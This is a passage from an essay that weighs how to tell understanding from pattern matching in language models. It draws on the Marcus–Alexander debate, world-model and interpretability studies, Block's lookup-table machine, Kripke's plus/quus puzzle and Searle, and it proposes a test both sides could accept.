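An accurate report can be equally uninformative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model just because it was trained to. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which two models reported how heavily they had weighted various attributes when making choices. The reported weights correlated with the weights that actually drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, rising to about 0.75 after training on accurate reports. But in the paper's own introspection tests, a simple program that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success there didn't require access to the models' internal workings.

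*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers better evidence that some reports depend on what they describe. It tracked a model that was learning to make certain choices. The model began to report those choices accurately much later in training than it began to make them, and it did so without any training in self-report. The experiments also suggested that the choices and the reports came to share a cause inside the model. This fits Anthropic's explanation, since a model can evidently learn a skill well before it can describe it.

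### Marcus and Alexander again

Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 learned only correlations between words. If they meant that a network trained only on prediction cannot build and use a model of its world, the Othello and taxi studies refute them. The large taxi network has the same design as GPT-2, with no built-in representation of space, but it learned the streets of Manhattan from lists of directions.

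The model trained on routes had advantages that GPT-2 and GPT-3 lacked, though. Its training data contained 91 million routes, or about 20,000 for every intersection, and its world had only a few thousand places and a fixed set of streets. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had to learn about lawyers, dry cleaners and dead cows from whatever people wrote about them. None of these studies examined the internal workings of GPT-2 or GPT-3 while it answered one of Marcus's questions, so he may have been right about what those models lacked.

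Studies of later language models have had mixed results. When Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then Austin. Replacing the representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer to Sacramento, so Claude was using the intermediate fact. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21 out of 1. The researchers did not test people, who might also be inconsistent when the same facts are worded differently.

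Alexander's view that world models come in degrees fits these results better than a simple yes or no. But world models have more than one property to measure. The table compares three of the taxi networks that Beckmann and colleagues examined.

| | Shortest routes | Random walks, large network | Random walks, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections where the position is reliably readable | 12.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
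| Intersections where changing the position usually changes the next turn correctly | 14.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 91.5% | 96.7% |
| Success with frequent detours | 0% | 63.1% | 77.5% |

The small random-walk network drives better than the large one because it loses track of its position about a third as often. Its map is no better overall, so better behaviour doesn't always mean a better world model.

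The results also count against Alexander's comparison of world models to utility functions in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. If that comparison were right, there would be nothing to find out about a system's world model beyond the system's score. On ordinary trips, the network trained on shortest routes and the one trained on random walks both produced valid routes 99 percent of the time, but only one of them had a good map. Marcus is right that having a world model is different from scoring well, even if he was too quick to infer from errors that systems lacked one.

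The same methods could settle some of their old arguments. Researchers could search one of the open models that recommend walking to the car wash for a representation of the fact that the car has to be there, strengthen that representation, and ask the question again. If the model then recommended driving, it had represented the fact but failed to use it, like the taxi network that lost track of its location. If a thorough search found nothing to strengthen, Marcus's diagnosis would be the better explanation.

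## Which standard of error would separate understanding from pattern matching

For most models, nobody has made such a search, so people still judge understanding mainly by answers. Alexander and Marcus have relied on several standards for this, often without stating them, and this section describes six. Each is a standard for judging whether a person or machine understands a particular topic, such as where people leave their keys.

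1. Few errors: the subject misses no more than a fixed share of fair questions on the topic, say 5 percent.
2. Humanlike errors: the questions it misses, and the wrong answers it gives, are mostly those of people who understand the topic.
3. Steadiness: its answers stay right when names, numbers or wording change, and they change when a fact that matters changes. An error counts against it only if the error persists across most versions of the question.
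4. Repair: when someone asks it to check all its answers, it corrects most of the wrong ones and keeps most of the right ones.
5. Agreement: its explanations of a concept match the way it uses the concept.
6. Mechanism: the process behind its answers represents the relevant facts and draws on them.

Only the mechanism standard requires anyone to know what goes on inside the subject.

### A machine that makes no errors

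In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any test of conversation without understanding anything. A typist can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block's programmers list every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, and store the list on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and repeats the process. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

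Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Even if the games are brilliant, they don't show that this person can play chess.

Block considers the objection that any program's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. He replies that a machine able to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as ours is our own even though our parents produced us. His argument shows that a machine could in principle give any number of sensible answers without understanding them. It doesn't show that GPT-3 understood nothing, because nobody at OpenAI wrote down GPT-3's answers.

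Block's machine could not exist in practice. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. That is fair, but it limits how far the example supports Marcus, because a real machine that answered sensibly for an hour could not be looking up stored replies.

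Block also points out that his machine would do much better than people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. A machine could perhaps match most people with far fewer stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks. This is a problem for the parity argument, because a test that allows for more human error is easier for a machine that understands nothing to pass.

### Six subjects

The table applies the standards to six subjects. "Yes" means the subject would count as understanding the topic. The patient is the split-brain man who said he had chosen a shovel to clean out a chicken shed, and his topic is what shovels and chicken sheds are. The entries for the current model rely mostly on the best results in the July 2026 study of errands by Li and colleagues. Several entries about people are informed guesses.

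| | Few errors | Humanlike errors | Steadiness | Repair | Agreement | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, on everyday objects | No | Yes | Partly | Unreliable | Partly | Probably |
| Exhausted doctor, on medicine | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes, after sleep | Yes | Probably |
| Confabulating patient, on shovels and sheds | No | Yes | No | No | No | Probably |
| Giant lookup table, on any topic | Yes | Yes, if its makers wish | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
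| GPT-3 in 2022, on Marcus's questions | No | Partly | Partly | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Current reasoning model, on errands | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The patient and the lookup table are near opposites. The patient knows what a shovel is for, but he fails four of the standards because he was wrong about why his hand had moved.

The lookup table meets every standard except the one about mechanism. Its makers can store a suitable reply to any question, including "Are you sure?" and "What do you mean by that?", and they could also store replies that contain the mistakes Aunt Bertha would make.

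### Where the standards go wrong

A standard based on the number of errors would fail the five-year-old and the doctor, who do understand, and pass the lookup table. It can also pass real systems that rely on word cues in the test. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of arguments. One argument was that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and BERT had to choose whether it went with "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers found that words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

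Comparing a machine's errors with ours measures how closely it resembles us, which is different from whether it understands. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Their mistakes might look very strange to us. A standard based on humanlike errors would also count GPT-4 as a step backwards from GPT-3, since GPT-4 had largely stopped falling for the trick questions that catch people.

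Steadiness is the best of the standards that use only behaviour, but testers can easily misapply it. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes a typical design with 677 pairs of school maths problems. In 341 pairs the second version changed the characters' names, and in 336 it changed only the format of the numbers, such as "60%" to "60 percent". A "flip" meant that a model got the original right and the new version wrong.

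Some flips from right to wrong would happen even if names made no difference. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of both versions right, and luck alone decides which ones. It will then flip on 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, of the pairs, and get another 9 percent wrong in the original and right in the new version. The names matter systematically only if the flips clearly outnumber these reverse cases.

Another difficulty is that changing the numbers also changes the mathematics, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes. A child who can add one trophy to two may fail with 4,817 and 2,968. That failure is evidence about the child's arithmetic, not about whether the child understands piles of trophies.

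A model's answers can also be stable without depending much on whether the problem makes sense. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, reworded 100 school maths problems to different degrees. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini got 98 percent of the originals right and about 97 percent of the reworded ones, in an average that gave the heaviest rewording the most weight. But when Golsefid gave the problems an impossible premise, o4-mini and two other models objected only 7 or 8 percent of the time, and otherwise usually calculated a number. The smallest model, phi4-mini, did worst on the original problems but objected 47 percent of the time.

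The instructions asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections. That can't be the whole explanation, because under the same instructions the models objected at least 92 percent of the time when a problem left out essential information. All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Even so, a test of steadiness should include some changes that should alter the answer and some that shouldn't.

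Testers also need to decide how consistently a model must solve variants of a problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that uses olympiad problems whose numbers the organisers can vary. A model that solves the original problem counts as robust if it also solves at least half of the variants. A model that solved 60 percent of them would therefore pass, although the organisers can leave out borderline cases. A claim of understanding should require a good deal more than 60 percent.

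Repair is an unreliable standard for people who are stubborn or eager to please. A confabulating patient may defend a false story, and a child may change a right answer because an adult has asked twice. Suppose a model, when asked to check its answers, corrects 60 percent of the wrong ones but also abandons 55 percent of the right ones. It has mostly learned to change its answers when asked to check them.

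Testing whether people's explanations agree with their use of a concept would identify students who can recite a definition but can't apply it. It would also detect what Mancoridis and colleagues call Potemkin understanding. But skilled people who explain badly would fail the test too. For example, a five-year-old who correctly says "went" could tell you very little about irregular verbs.

### Which mechanisms count

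Judging a system by its mechanism correctly rules out the lookup table, but only because everyone already agrees that lookup tables don't understand. Block admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. He argues only that at least one kind of process doesn't count, so many others could.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers a more exact test. Let *N* be the number of independent outputs a system can produce and *C* the length of its full description in bits. Choi defines its intelligence density as

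I = log N / C

A single-digit multiplication table has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so *I* is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. As the table grows to cover larger numbers, *C* grows much faster than log *N*, and *I* falls towards zero. A procedure for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get, so *I* grows without limit. Choi says the table memorises while the procedure knows. *I* is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a version of Block's machine that stores every possible 100-word conversation from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

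Choi's measure can distinguish between systems that give identical answers. A short program that can add numbers of any length counts as knowing addition, but an electronic circuit built to add 32-bit numbers does not, because adding longer numbers would take a bigger circuit. The program counts even though it can't tell when a problem calls for addition. Choi separates intelligence from consciousness and leaves understanding for another paper. Still, the measure can distinguish a rule from a list, and having a rule is part of what people mean by understanding.

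In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a network that moved from a list of memorized answers to a general rule during training. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

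The researchers worked out what the network had learned. It treats each number as a turn around a circle, so that *a* is *a*/113 of a full turn, and it adds two numbers by combining their turns. It then in effect gives every possible answer *c* a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five values of *k*. Each cosine is 1 when *c* is the right answer. With *k* = 1 the neighbouring answers score nearly as well, because the curve is flat at the top. Larger values of *k* give sharper peaks but also put peaks in the wrong places, and adding all five leaves only the right answer with a high score everywhere.

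Early in training, the network would have scored perfectly on the sums it had practised, even though it had only memorised them. Testing it on new sums would have revealed this, and so would examining its internal workings. The researchers could also switch off either the circuit that did the addition or everything else, and watch one method replace the other.

Large language models are much harder to check. Štefánik and colleagues want competitors to predict from a model's internal workings whether its solution to a problem will still work if the problem changes. Their two starting methods, tried on one small model, were right 58 and 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Beckmann and Queloz also find that models keep crude shortcuts alongside better mechanisms. The network that represents the Othello board, for example, seems to rely less on that representation in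 the last few moves of a game. So the mechanism standard applies to particular answers, because a model may understand what it is doing in one answer and take a shortcut in the next.

### Plus and quus

All of these standards except mechanism require a tester to know which answers are errors. The philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raised a puzzle about how anyone could know this, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models.

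Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125, but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition. Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, and if you meant quus, you should have answered 5 instead of 125.

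The same question arises whenever someone marks an answer wrong. A pupil who writes 47 + 38 = 75 may have forgotten to carry the one, or may be correctly following a rule that never carries. More sums will help to tell which. But even a tester who eliminates every alternative rule they think of can't eliminate them all, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of answers and disagree about the next one.

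Kripke rejects the natural reply that you meant plus if you would have given the sum of any two numbers you were asked about, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If the rule is whatever someone is disposed to do, a pupil who always forgets to carry never gets a sum wrong. Barman and colleagues add that the sceptic can ask the same question again about the disposition, since nothing in the cases so far shows how it extends to larger numbers.

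Kripke answers that other people settle what counts as correct. A teacher would correct a child who answered 5, for example. Barman and colleagues think this helps people more than machines, because people learn and speak among others who keep correcting them, whereas a model taking a benchmark faces only a fixed set of past judgements. That is true during the test, but Beckmann and Queloz point out that others assess a model's answers in training and once it is in use, so the difference may be one of degree.

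The puzzle applies equally to people, so it is no reason to think that machines understand less than people do. Because of it, testers should say in advance which rule they are testing for and which rival rules they want to exclude. If they decide afterwards, an admirer can call every error a slip, and a critic can attribute every success to some other rule that happens to give the same answer.

Barman and colleagues expect someone who has learned a rule to become gradually less accurate as problems get longer, because of memory lapses and similar slips. If the person has learned something closer to quus, their accuracy should collapse beyond a certain length. Barman and colleagues gave models a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to record every step. The open model Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 percent right with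 35-digit numbers.

Random slips could explain most of that decline. If the chance of a slip is the same at each digit, a 35-digit sum is like seven five-digit sums, and the expected accuracy is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. With only 100 sums at each length, 39 percent is not clearly different. Llama-3.1-70B started at 82 percent, so a constant slip rate would have left it at about 25 percent with 35 digits, but it got none right. Llama's chance of a slip at each digit therefore rose with length, while Qwen's may have stayed the same.

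The written steps complicate this, because only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the procedure. In the other 66, it evidently reached the answer another way or made mistakes in the record that didn't affect the answer. Someone who has added in columns since childhood might do the same if told to use an unfamiliar notation. A right answer is therefore poor evidence that a model followed the procedure it was given, but the model may still have a good procedure of its own.

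### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Some philosophers and scientists think it is a mistake to ask for a single verdict. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense and 49 percent disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest there may be several modes of understanding. The human mode uses little data and builds compact models of what causes what. Language models might have another, based on an enormous number of statistical connections, which would be better for some problems and worse for others.

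They ask whether it would still make sense to call such connections "shortcuts" if they did everything that human understanding does. They compare this to quantum mechanics, which some critics have long said lets physicists calculate without understanding. In the BERT example, relying on the word "not" was a shortcut because it stopped working when the test changed. This suggests that a connection that kept working through every relevant change would not be a shortcut.

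Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, which makes it easier to say what an error shows. Conceptual understanding is having a single representation for the many ways a thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet had a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures and to descriptions in different languages. When researchers turned this representation up to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Understanding the state of the world means connecting such concepts into facts and tracking those facts as they change. Principled understanding is grasping the rule behind many facts, as the network did with addition that wraps around.

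GPT-2's claim that someone from Mykonos speaks Creole would then be a gap in its facts, since it correctly filled the blank with a language. Losing track of the keys in the pub is a failure to keep up with a changing situation. When GPT-3 couldn't settle between no milk and 49 gallons, it had the information that the cow was dead but didn't apply the principle that dead cows give no milk. Marcus attributes all three errors to the lack of a world model, but that explanation is too general to suggest what to test next.

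This approach could make understanding too easy to claim, because anyone can defend a model that fails by saying it has a different kind of understanding. A new kind is worth recognising only if we can use it to predict which questions the model will get right and wrong. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues more modestly that it is now hard to maintain that the leading models don't understand language at all, even if they understand it differently from people. That seems right, but Marcus's questions about lawyers, keys and cows tested understanding of the world, not just of language.

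### Those who say behaviour can't decide

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the person inside follows the book to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle held that neither the person nor anything else in the room understands Chinese, and he later argued that understanding depends on the brain's biological powers. Choi replies that a finite rulebook can't list the answer to every arithmetic question, so a rulebook that can answer any of them must contain general methods. This makes the room quite unlike Block's machine, but Searle could accept Choi's point and still say that the methods only move symbols around.

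Another worry is that a language model has never encountered the things its words refer to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990 likened such a system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes a third position, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. It holds that following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can correct you and ask for your reasons. On this view, understanding is a status people have within such a practice, and looking for it inside a machine misunderstands what kind of thing it is. Searle, by contrast, thinks understanding is inside people and missing from machines.

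On Searle's view, GPT-3 would have understood nothing even if it had answered every question perfectly, so its mistakes are irrelevant to whether it understands. Marcus therefore can't combine this view with his argument from errors, which assumes that a system with understanding would behave differently from one without it. Alexander can't use the view either, because it implies that better answers don't show that a model has gained any understanding.

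### Terms both men could accept

Alexander and Marcus both treat answers as evidence, so they could agree on a test in advance. The test should cover steadiness and repair, and also mechanism where researchers can look inside the model. Both have already tested for steadiness in some form. Marcus showed that his simple network could copy even numbers but not odd ones, and Alexander reworded the prompts about Trenton and the keys to see whether GPT-3's answers changed.

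Alexander and Marcus would first have to agree on a specific claim, for example that a model keeps track of where things are in short everyday stories. Marcus and Davis could then write several hundred pairs of stories about someone going home from a pub. In one story of each pair the person takes the keys home, and in the other the person leaves them in the pub. Before any model saw the stories, attentive adults would answer them under the same instructions, and Alexander could remove any story on which the adults disagreed. The score would be how often the model answers that the keys are at home when the person took them there, minus how often it gives that answer when the person left them in the pub. Li and colleagues calculated a similar difference for errands. The two men might set the pass mark at 90 percent of the adults' score.

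The tester would then ask the model to check every answer. If it corrected its errors and kept its right answers, the errors would count as slips. For an open model, a third party would also look for a representation of where the keys are, alter it, and see whether the answer changed to match. A model that failed the stories but had an accurate representation would be like the taxi network, which had a good map but lost its place on it. A model that passed the stories using some irrelevant cue would be a pattern matcher, as Marcus says. If nobody could look inside the model, a pass would be strong but not conclusive evidence of a world model.

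This test counts errors only on questions that attentive adults answer consistently, and it compares the model with those adults. It doesn't measure whether the errors are humanlike, because a mind could understand keys and still make unfamiliar mistakes about them. It also leaves out explanations, because children explain badly.

Marcus would have to stop citing single absurd errors as evidence about understanding. He would also have to accept that a network that met the standard had a world model, even if nobody found explicit symbols in it. He wrote in 2022 that he could retire if language models ever stopped being inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, but he didn't say what score would persuade him. He could still complain that models are unreliable, since one that met the standard might be too unreliable for a hospital.

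Alexander would have to stop citing the five-year-old to defend a model that ignored what happened to the keys. He would also have to accept that two systems with the same score can differ in whether they have a world model, which his comparison with utility functions rules out. And he could not look for a more favourable prompt after the model had failed.

The couch and lamp questions that Li and colleagues used in July 2026 are close to the first part of such a test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well on them as the human raters. But the questions are about whether an errand requires a car, and DeepSeek's score does not show how it would do on stories about keys, or what it represents while it answers.
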